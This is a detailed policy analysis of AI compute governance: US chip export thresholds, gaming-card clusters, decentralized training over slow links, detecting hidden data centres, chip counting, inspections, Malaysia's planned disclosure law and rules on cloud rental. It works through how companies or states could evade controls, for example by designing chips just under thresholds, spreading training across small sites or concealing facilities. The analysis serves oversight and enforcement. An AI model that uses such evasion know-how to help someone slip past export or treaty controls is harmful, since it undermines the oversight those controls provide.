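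Requiring designers to get BIS approval shifts more of the vetting to BIS, which can use intelligence reports and interview company officers in ways a foundry can't. It also gives BIS time to investigate before production starts. After 31 December, designers must apply for approval to rely on authorised status, and the rule's effectiveness will depend on how thoroughly BIS examines them.

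## Clusters built from many weaker or consumer chips

A buyer who can't get controlled chips can combine many weaker ones instead, either data-centre chips that score below the control threshold or gaming cards. Under a limit on each chip, a Chinese company can fill a hall with chips just below the limit and get the computing power that the rule was meant to deny it. Inspectors can't fix this, because the company hasn't broken the rule. A limit on total computing power would prohibit the same cluster.

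### Chips designed to fit the threshold

To escape the October 2022 rule, Nvidia cut the A800's link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test in 2023, partly to simplify exporters' calculations. It kept a limit of 4,800 on a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

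The density test makes it harder to get round the 4,800 TPP limit with smaller chips. It puts a data-centre chip in the most tightly controlled class if the chip scores at least 1,600 TPP and has a density of 5.92 or more. If a designer split the H100 into four, each quarter would score only 3,958 TPP, but it would still be covered because its density would remain 19.4. Splitting the H100 into ten would avoid the density test, because each piece would score 1,583 TPP, just below the 1,600 threshold.

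Nvidia's H20 narrowly avoided a lighter class of control, which began at 2,400 TPP, or at 1,600 for chips with a performance density of at least 3.2. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It would take 5,068 H20s to match the TPP of 758 H100s, but only 632 to match their memory capacity, and the H20 also reads its memory faster than the H100. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

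Gaming chips face only the 4,800 limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored 5,285, so the company made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that scored about 4,707. Its successor, the RTX 5090 D, scores 4,750.

### Limits on the total

US rules have also limited total computing power since 2022. They define a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or half as many 64-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. Anyone who knowingly supplies US-controlled goods for such a system in China needs a licence, even if the goods would not otherwise need one. In 2023 the bureau extended this rule to the other countries under a US arms embargo. About 1,900 RTX 5090s in one room would meet the definition, but a shop that sells 20 of them to a stranger doesn't know about the rest. The same cards spread over a larger space would fall outside the definition.

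The Remote Access Rule also limits the total, to 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Proposed treaties would set much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips would count as one cluster if they share a site, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work on the same task over any network.

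A limit on a buyer's total computing power is harder to design around than a limit on each chip, but it is also harder to enforce. An exporter can check one chip's score on a data sheet, but checking a total requires knowing how many chips the buyer already has and which other buyers it works with.

### How many gaming cards equal 758 H100s

The RTX 5090, which Nvidia released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, has a TPP of about 6,704. The table uses Nvidia's published figures to compare it with a cluster of 758 H100s, the fewest whose combined TPP exceeds 12,000,000.

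| Measure | 758 H100s | One RTX 5090 | Cards needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 12,000,656 | 6,704 | 1,791 |
| 16-bit arithmetic as used in training, trillion operations per second | 749,662 | 209.5 | 3,579 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 60,640 | 32 | 1,895 |
| Speed of reading memory, gigabytes per second | 2,539,300 | 1,792 | 1,418 |
| Fastest link to other chips, gigabytes per second | 682,200 | 128 | 5,330 |

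TPP overstates the RTX 5090's training performance relative to the H100's. Training usually keeps its running totals at 32-bit precision to avoid rounding errors, which halves the RTX 5090's speed but doesn't slow the H100. At that precision, a buyer needs twice as many RTX 5090s to match an H100 cluster as a calculation based on TPP would give.

The links between chips are a bigger problem. Eight H100s in a server exchange data over dedicated connections at up to 900 gigabytes per second each. The RTX 5090 lacks such a connection and must use the computer's general-purpose slot, which is about seven times slower. Buying 5,330 cards would match the total on paper, but more cards also have to exchange more data.

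Cost would not deter many buyers. The H100s would cost $23.7 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16. At list price, 3,579 gaming cards would cost $7.2 million, although shops have often charged more and this figure excludes the computers that hold the cards. The cards would draw about 2.1 megawatts, compared with 0.5 for the H100s. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $1.3 million a year.

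Workshops have already adapted gaming cards for data centres. In late 2023, technology news sites reported that Chinese workshops were moving the processors and memory of RTX 4090s onto slimmer boards, with coolers suited to crowded servers. Sellers later offered RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. These changes don't speed up the links between cards.

### Training over slow links

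In ordinary training, chips exchange results at every step, so a slow link leaves them idle. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) tested this on eight A100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, which shared the work of processing long texts. Cutting the link speed from 100 gigabits per second to 300 megabits per second, the speed of a good home connection, made training more than 20 times slower, although the chips' TPP was unchanged. When the data sent between chips was compressed, the slow setup trained the model almost as fast as the 100-gigabit one.

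Low-bandwidth training reduces both how often sites exchange data and how much they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to train a model with 72 billion parameters at up to 20 sites connected by the internet. Each round went as follows:

1. Every site started with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trained its copy alone for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes.
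3. The site worked out how much each parameter had changed over those steps.
4. From every block of 4,096 changes, it kept the 64 largest and rounded each to two bits. It saved what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's changes, so that small but persistent changes eventually got through.
5. The sites uploaded these compressed updates, downloaded everyone else's and applied the average, which made all the copies identical again.

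Compression shrinks each update by a factor of about 146, from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Because the sites also exchange updates only once every 30 steps, total traffic falls by a factor of about 4,400.

Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. That figure may not hold at the upload limit they assume, 110 megabits per second, because sending 2 gigabytes would then take more than 140 seconds. The real links were probably faster.

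This method requires every site to hold the whole model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 72 billion parameters needs about 1,150 gigabytes, the combined memory of 36 RTX 5090s. Scher and colleagues considered this requirement when they set their memory limit at 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. The limit would restrict an unmonitored site to a model of about 80 billion parameters.

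A different method avoids that restriction. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided a model into seven stages and gave each machine only one of them. The machines passed compressed intermediate results from stage to stage. Every 20 steps, machines with the same stage averaged a random 5 per cent of their parameters without pausing training. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites earlier work finding that dividing a model into stages needs less communication per unit of computation as models grow. Slow links may therefore matter less for large models than small experiments suggest.

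### The largest runs so far

The table's totals for the first three runs are estimates based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token (word fragment) of training text. Avraham and colleagues measured the total for Pluralis-8B, which they trained with Agora.

| Run | Parameters | Sites and hardware | Reported efficiency | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites, 112 H100s in all | 82% of time spent computing | 6 × 10^22 |
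| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | Approved participants over the internet | Not reported | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 sites, usually 8 B200s each | 94.5% of time spent computing | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | About 60 volunteer machines at a time, plus 44 run by the organisers | 63% of the output of H100s in one place, per unit of computing power | 3.1 × 10^22 |

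The efficiency figures measure different things, and time spent computing leaves out any harm to the model from exchanging updates less often. Total computation is also a poor guide to how well a model performs. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, Consilience scored 24.2 per cent on a four-option multiple-choice exam, about what guessing would achieve. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as much text.

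Only Pluralis-8B relied on gaming cards, and only partly. Of the 330 volunteer machines, 55 per cent had RTX 4090s or 5090s, and the rest had workstation or data-centre cards. The organisers' own machines handled all of the first and last stages. Over 40 days, the run averaged about 8,900 trillion operations per second. Three ordinary H100 servers running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could have matched that.

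These runs are still far from the frontier. Meta used about 80 times as much computation as Covenant-72B to train Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Large companies may also spread their training over several sites, but Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run at a dozen sites, each of which would be an enormous data centre.

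But an evader only has to reach the limit in the rule, not the frontier. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed caps of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 operations. Suppose an RTX 5090 runs at 40 per cent of its peak training speed and loses a further 37 per cent to slow links, as in the Pluralis run. The table shows how many cards would reach each cap in a year, and how many sites they would need if each stayed below the 16-H100 limit.

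| Cap on operations | RTX 5090s needed | Sites with 37 cards each | Cost of cards at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 600 | 17 | $1.2 million |
| 10^25 | 6,000 | 163 | $12 million |
| 10^27 | 600,000 | about 16,000 | $1.2 billion |

A small company could manage the first row, but the last would be a huge undertaking even for a state. Nobody has shown that the Pluralis method would stay as efficient with thousands of sites. *SPICE* (2026) describes a newer method in which each site exchanges smaller updates with more partners. This reduces the loss of quality as the number of copies grows, so the limit may change.

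Adapting an existing model may be even easier. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that initial training needs the most communication, while fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are easier to spread across sites. An evader could download a strong open model and do only this later training on scattered cards. Scher and colleagues propose a lower cap of 10^23 operations for such work. Under the same assumptions, 60 RTX 5090s could reach that cap in a year.

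### What could reveal such a cluster

Sales records offer the best chance of detecting a new cluster. Few gamers buy more than one card, so an order for 1,800 stands out. But manufacturers ship tens of millions of graphics cards a year, and a buyer could split the order among many shops. Scher and colleagues propose that governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, or three RTX 5090s. Such monitoring might catch a careless buyer, but not volunteers who already own their cards.

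Customs data are weaker evidence because shipments of gaming cards are ordinary trade and customs codes group the cards with other computer parts. The declared model and value can help if the country controls that model. Otherwise, even accurate papers can contain no information about the cluster the cards will join.

On-chip identity checks would probably miss these clusters too. Nvidia's location software relies on confidential-computing functions that the company offers on data-centre chips but generally not on gaming cards. Nvidia could add a signing key to future gaming cards, but the checks would still not cover the tens of millions already sold.

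The power used at each site depends on how widely the owner spreads the cards. The 3,579 cards would draw as much power as a small data centre if they were all in one hall. A site with 37 cards would draw about 21 kilowatts, which small commercial buildings often use.

Network traffic is harder to hide. In a run like Covenant-72B with 20 sites, each site would download about 37 gigabytes every 21 minutes, or 2.5 terabytes a day. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests looking at how much data a group of machines exchanges and with which addresses, but warns that operators can delay their exchanges to disguise the pattern. Delays don't reduce the total volume, so an internet provider could still notice a small office that downloads terabytes every day, although it would also flag some video studios and backup services.

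A training run spread across many sites also needs a coordinator. Avraham and colleagues' system authenticated every machine and kept a permanent record of which ones took part and when. The Covenant-72B sites exchanged their updates through one commercial storage service, Cloudflare R2. A covert organiser would avoid publicity but would still need to know which machines to trust. An informant or a seized server could therefore expose the whole network, while a raid on one volunteer's home might recover only a seventh of the model.

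*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) attributes to Mueller the more sceptical view that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure. The figures above support this view for caps around 10^24 operations, but much less for caps around 10^27. Baker, Kulp and colleagues take a middle position in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They say states must rule out large hidden collections of scattered chips, but they design their methods for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months.

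### Registering everything above 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-H100 limit to make illegal training slow. At half of its peak 8-bit speed, a site with 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations. Twenty such sites working together would take 37 days if linking them lost no efficiency, or 58 days at the efficiency of the Pluralis run. The draft treaty counts chips that work together as one cluster, so this would be a breach, but inspectors would have to discover that 20 apparently lawful sites were connected. In Koopmanschap and Barten's list, the two other proposals with a registration limit set it at the equivalent of about 100 and 1,000 H100s. These higher limits would leave far more room for such pooling.

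Owners above the 16-H100 limit would have 120 days to move their chips to a declared facility that inspectors can visit. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Governments would update the register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction.

Scher and colleagues expect little effect on hobbyists, because few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of chips. Reaching the limit with H100s would cost about that much, but 38 RTX 5090s would also exceed it, and they cost about $76,000 at list price. The draft's definition of an AI chip can include hardware that people could repurpose for AI, so animation studios, university laboratories and gaming cafés might have to register. A café with 161 PCs would exceed the memory limit even if each had only an 8-gigabyte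 graphics card. The treaty body could exempt such places, but that would give evaders a reason to pose as one.

The limit might also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 38 gaming cards would have to fall to about 13 after one year, four after two and one after three. They consider monitoring ordinary home computers undesirable even if it were possible, which is one reason their treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training.

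## Undeclared clusters and the monitoring of sites

A registration limit like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty depends on owners declaring their clusters. An owner who does not may keep a cluster in a building that the enforcer does not know is a data centre, or in a hidden hall of a declared data centre.

Chips can also go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre that nobody had to report. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* notes that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and doesn't make data centres disclose their end users. An enforcer looking for missing chips may know as little about a cluster there as about an undeclared one, even though its owner has broken no reporting rule.

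Monitoring from outside helps most with finding secret buildings. It does little to reveal a hidden hall inside a declared data centre, which is expected to have cooling plant and a large power supply. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the computing equipment at a Google site in Nebraska at 237 megawatts. A hidden 10-megawatt hall would add about 4 per cent to that, while TechSpot reports that estimates based on cooling equipment can be wrong by a factor of two. Inspectors inside the building would have a better chance of finding the hall. For ordinary sites, the remedy is a law requiring owners to report them.

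### What gives a data centre away

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to remove. A site that draws 10 megawatts therefore releases about 10 megawatts of heat outdoors, day and night. The chillers and cooling towers that release this heat are hard to hide at a large site and show up in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* describes how its researchers look for them.

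Infrared images can show whether the equipment is running. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a blog post by SynMax, a company that monitors construction sites, describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt unit that had reportedly started up in October 2025. The cooling equipment was already on the roof but uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the unit was not yet operating. Drones get a closer view than satellites, but a government can keep them out of its airspace.

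Cooling towers also evaporate water. Removing 10 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporation takes about 350,000 litres a day, which a water company would notice. But a building that uses little water could still house a cluster. According to EdgeProp's *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity*, all the data centres in Kuala Lumpur, Selangor and Putrajaya together use only 470,000 litres a day.

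Electricity records can also point to a data centre, because its demand stays steady at night, when most commercial buildings use much less power. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. An application for a large new grid connection can alert the utility before any chips arrive, but a foreign enforcer would need the utility's cooperation to see either the application or the bills.

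Building permits and equipment orders can also reveal a site before it opens. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers, which would cost about $350 million at the price in the Lui case, and the site also needs transformers and chillers. But lawful builders are often secretive too. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that the United States has no public list of planned data centres and that Meta used a holding company called Wildcat LLC. Yglesias (2026), in *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, describes failing to find the number of data centres built in 2025. An unfamiliar company name on a permit is therefore weak evidence of evasion.

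Other instruments are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Vibration sensors can detect the fans and compressors of an underground site, but only from nearby. Internet traffic reveals little about a training run at a single site, because the chips exchange their results over the site's internal network.

### How detection fades as sites shrink

Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites of three sizes and asked whether anything would distinguish each from an ordinary building. The last column of the table is a separate calculation that assumes H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed.

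| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 29 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | 293 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A few indoor units with outdoor condensers | 8 years |

The largest of these sites stands out because its cooling plant is unusually large for the building. Cooling towers of this kind make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The chips and their supporting equipment fit in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

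A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents is cooled by long boxes on the roof or beside the building, like those at many hospitals and hotels. With 100 H100-equivalents, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. Its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners found on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings, and millions of businesses draw similar amounts of power.

Joshua Clymer tested a classifier, a program that labels buildings in satellite images as data centres or not. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four below that level, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

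That is a small sample for drawing a line at 10 megawatts. With four misses out of four, the true detection rate for small sites could still be as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites above 10 megawatts. If there were 20 and all were found, the true rate for those sites could be as low as 86 per cent, at the same confidence level. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis. They think it shows that sites of that size can be detected, but doesn't establish the smallest site that could be found with more effort or an intelligence agency's equipment.

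Even so, the proposed rules would cover sites much smaller than those satellites can find. All the registration limits in the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared are at or below about 1,000 H100s, and the US threshold for remote access is 758. Satellites are better suited to enforcing a high cap on training, because a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach 10^27 operations, though it could reach 10^25 in a month. Distributed training makes detection harder, because an evader can divide the work among sites that are each too small to notice.

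As chips become more efficient, sites below the 10-megawatt limit will also be able to hold more computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, 10 megawatts of computing equipment at Google's Omaha site now supplies about 8,400 H100-equivalents, and would supply about 22,900 by the third quarter of 2028. Even if satellites could still find every 10-megawatt site, they would then miss clusters nearly three times as powerful as those they miss now.

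### Counting the world's chips

Instead of searching for buildings, an enforcer can add up the chips that manufacturers have sold and subtract those with known owners. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*:

20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, about 1.12 million belong to companies in China and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million untraced. A hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are untraced, so they treat a million as a rough upper bound on its size.

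They describe these figures as numbers of chips, but the unit appears to be the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about 25 per cent of the world total, which would make the total about 20 million.

The remainder is not evidence of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI attributes much of it to the dozens of smaller cloud companies and to projects that governments support but companies mostly own. Some of the chips may not be running yet, because Epoch AI generally counts a chip once its designer has delivered it to a customer. That customer may be a server maker, and the chip can take months to reach a data centre and start work.

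The bound is loose in the other direction too. The ownership figures are estimates from sales reports and analysts, and the range for Google's own chips alone, 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, is wider than the million that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unexplained. Epoch AI also leaves smuggled chips out of its total for China, so those chips may be listed under an owner that no longer has them.

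Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, either. A company with 5 million H100-equivalents could put 2 per cent of them in a secret cluster of 100,000 without adding to the unexplained remainder. At the time of Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific sites. Epoch AI was looking for large sites, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes its warning that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power.

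Ownership has become more concentrated, which should make an official count easier. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five US companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A government with the power to demand those companies' records could account for most of the world's AI chips. It would still have to trace nearly 6 million H100-equivalents belonging to other owners.

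### Hiding a large site

Deliberate concealment weakens all these methods, though hiding one sign can strengthen another. If a site generates its own electricity, its consumption does not appear in the utility's records. But a generator that is 40 per cent efficient burns 25 megawatts of fuel to supply 10 megawatts of electricity, so the site releases about 25 megawatts of heat instead of 10 and needs regular fuel deliveries or a pipeline. An underground site hides its servers from satellites but still has to release their heat.

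Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end, drawing about 100 megawatts, would be difficult to conceal. They also say that researchers have studied concealment too little to know its limits.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that modelled covert AI projects for a proposed agreement between the United States and China, is more optimistic. Its *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and other companies would lead investigators to others. If the same share applied to the stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 300,000 would remain missing, enough to fill one 300-megawatt site or thirty 10-megawatt sites.

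This estimate assumes that both governments open their companies' records and want the search to succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of a million is based on public information, so the two figures don't contradict each other. The modellers also disagreed among themselves, and *Additional research for Plan A* calls the work a best guess with "substantial uncertainty".

### Staff who might report a hidden site

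A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, and any of them might report it. Suppose each person who knows about the site has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With five people, the chance of at least one report that year is about 5 per cent. With 50 it is 39 per cent, and with 500 it is over 99 per cent.

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies partly on the risk that insiders will talk. MIRI argues that a large illegal network would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of small sites, and that its organisers could never be sure everyone would stay silent. MIRI's proposed treaty would offer whistleblowers rewards and safe harbour. The argument is weaker for a single site on a military base, where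 a government can choose loyal staff and watch their families.

Baker and colleagues give whistleblowing, staff interviews and intelligence work more weight than satellite images, which they treat as a supplement. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are. Interviewers can question several employees separately and look for inconsistencies, though well-prepared staff may give matching answers. An insider's report also has an advantage over an infrared image because it can include an address, a date and the number of chips.

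### Challenge inspections

If a tip or a satellite image points to an undeclared site, someone has to look inside. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, whether or not the host country has declared it. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such inspections.

Existing treaties differ on who may demand such a visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The treaty organisation's executive council can block the request only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. In the nuclear system, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decides where to ask for access, and governments can only give it information. The first arrangement lets a state demand an inspection even when the agency is reluctant to act, but a state could misuse it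 to see a rival's data centre.

Under the chemical weapons rules, the host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, five days in all. The host may also cover sensitive equipment if it tries to show its compliance in some other way. The IAEA can move faster in countries that have accepted its Additional Protocol, where it usually gives 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building at a site its inspectors are already visiting.

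Five days would be more than enough to empty a small AI site. A hundred H100s fill 13 servers, which fit in one lorry. Moving 1,250 servers would be much more conspicuous, particularly because the convention requires the host to start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. AI inspectors would need such a rule even more than chemical inspectors do, because chips leave no residue. In 2003, Iran delayed IAEA sampling at a workshop in Tehran for months and renovated the building, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. AI inspectors in an empty server hall would find cooling pipes and heavy power cables, from which they might infer what the hall was for but not how many chips it had held.

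A refusal can still be useful evidence. When North Korea refused the IAEA access to two suspected sites in 1993, the agency's board found the country in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise include a presumption that a party that won't cooperate is hiding a violation, and make the refusal itself a breach. Without such a rule, a government with a hidden cluster would be better off refusing every visit.

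The right to demand an inspection is also worth little if nobody uses it. No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since the treaty took effect in 1997, despite several public accusations. A government that demands a visit risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may expose the source of its information. An AI agreement could reduce the embarrassment by requiring a few such visits every year, so that each one would seem less like an accusation.

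### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia is preparing a law that would make companies disclose a data centre's operator and location, the number of AI chips they import and their electricity consumption. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, described the plan on 12 November 2026, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the government expects to put the bill to parliament in 2027.

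Comparing imports with electricity use could expose a large diversion. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. The roughly 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed would therefore need about 70 megawatts if they were H100s, or 100 megawatts if they were B200s. If a company had declared that many working chips at one site but the site used only 5 megawatts, officials would have good reason to visit.

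Smaller discrepancies would be hard to interpret. Ten thousand H100s need about 14 megawatts at full load, so a reading of 7 megawatts could mean that half the chips are gone or that all of them are running at half load. Chips may also wait a long time between import and installation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. EdgeProp reports that Malaysian data centres use only about half the power they declare, which suggests that low readings are normal there. Malaysia also plans to charge operators for power that they reserve and don't use, which would make it more expensive to pretend that a data centre is still working after its chips have gone.

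The minister has not said whether companies would have to report serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites. Without either, an owner could replace diverted chips with older ones that draw the same power. The reporting duty would also apply only to chips under US export controls, so a hall full of gaming cards below the US threshold would not have to be reported.

Disclosure might not reveal who uses the chips either. In November the trade ministry still had no details of operators' customers in China, although people in the industry told The Straits Times that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. An analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post points out that some operators supply only the building, power and cooling, and may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power.

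## Renting computing power through cloud providers

A disclosure law like Malaysia's could account for every chip in a data centre without showing officials who was using them. If a company in Shanghai rents a thousand H100s in Johor, the chips stay with the provider that lawfully bought them. Renting becomes a way to evade a rule when the rule forbids that customer to have the computing power, and either the customer hides its identity or the provider doesn't ask for it.

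Hardware checks would find nothing wrong, because every chip is where it should be and the site's electricity use matches its declared stock. The evidence is in the provider's contracts, invoices and usage logs, so enforcement depends mainly on know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

### What Chinese companies have rented

As the United States tightened its chip controls in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips. The National Law Review attributes this largely to data centres built to sell computing power to China. According to JPMorgan figures in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to addresses in Singapore rose from 8 to 22 per cent after the controls began, though a billing address doesn't show where the chips went or who used them.

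The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecoms company had bought them in 32 GB200 racks for about $100 million. The racks have a combined TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold in the Remote Access Rule. The deal was legal under the usual reading of the law at the time.

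In June 2025 the same newspaper described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. If each server held eight H100s, that was about 2,400 chips, three times the threshold. Because the engineers carried the data by hand, an internet provider would have seen little of it.

The US government has also alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used Nvidia chips through data centres in East Asia, according to NDTV Profit, which does not say how many chips.

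Nobody has published a reliable total for rented computing power. About half of 1.4 gigawatts of Malaysian data-centre capacity reportedly serves the Chinese market, and it could power about 500,000 H100s if all of it ran AI chips at full load. The real number must be much lower, because data centres also run websites, video services and storage, and Malaysian sites use only about half the power they declare. But even a quarter of that number would be 125,000 H100s in one country. Epoch AI's total for all published smuggling allegations is almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, so renting could plausibly supply computing power on a similar scale to smuggling.

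### The law before November 2026

BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity was not an export. It reaffirmed this advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The advice predated large AI models, but cloud companies continued to rely on it after BIS began controlling AI chips in 2022.

In January 2024 BIS proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules that would have required US cloud providers to record each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the customer). Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would have given officials information without banning ordinary rentals. It covered US providers and foreign resellers of their services,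 so it would not have applied to an independent Malaysian provider. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty.

In May 2025, BIS issued guidance that applied to cloud providers anywhere. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, exporters had to treat it as a red flag if a provider would use their chips to train models for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The concern was that the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List. A Chinese retailer could still rent chips to train a shopping assistant if the exporter was satisfied that the model had no such use.

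The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to chips. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. It is still not law in early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill, which could also carry the Act. If the Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

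### What the Remote Access Rule requires

BIS did not wait for the Act. Its new control applies to the hardware in a foreign data centre, and whether a licence is needed depends on who uses that hardware. Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan:

1. The seller obtains information about the data centre's customer checks. These must cover whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.
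2. It works out how much computing power the data centre provides, or will provide, to covered companies, those with their own or their ultimate parent's headquarters in one of those places.
3. If the total is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the seller needs a licence. BIS decides applications case by case.
4. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. The seller must resolve the doubt or get a licence before shipping.
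5. If no licence is needed, the seller must still warn the buyer that a later change of use could require one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

The presumption in step 4 stops a seller from avoiding trouble by asking no questions. It also gives a provider that wants more chips a reason to check its customers, though a provider that already has all the chips it needs has less to lose by refusing to answer.

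The duty continues after delivery. If the Japanese data centre later rents 1,000 of its H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Japan, even though the chips stay in the same racks. The owner or operator then needs a licence. According to WilmerHale, the requirement covers operators that had no part in importing the chips, as well as foreign data centres run by US companies.

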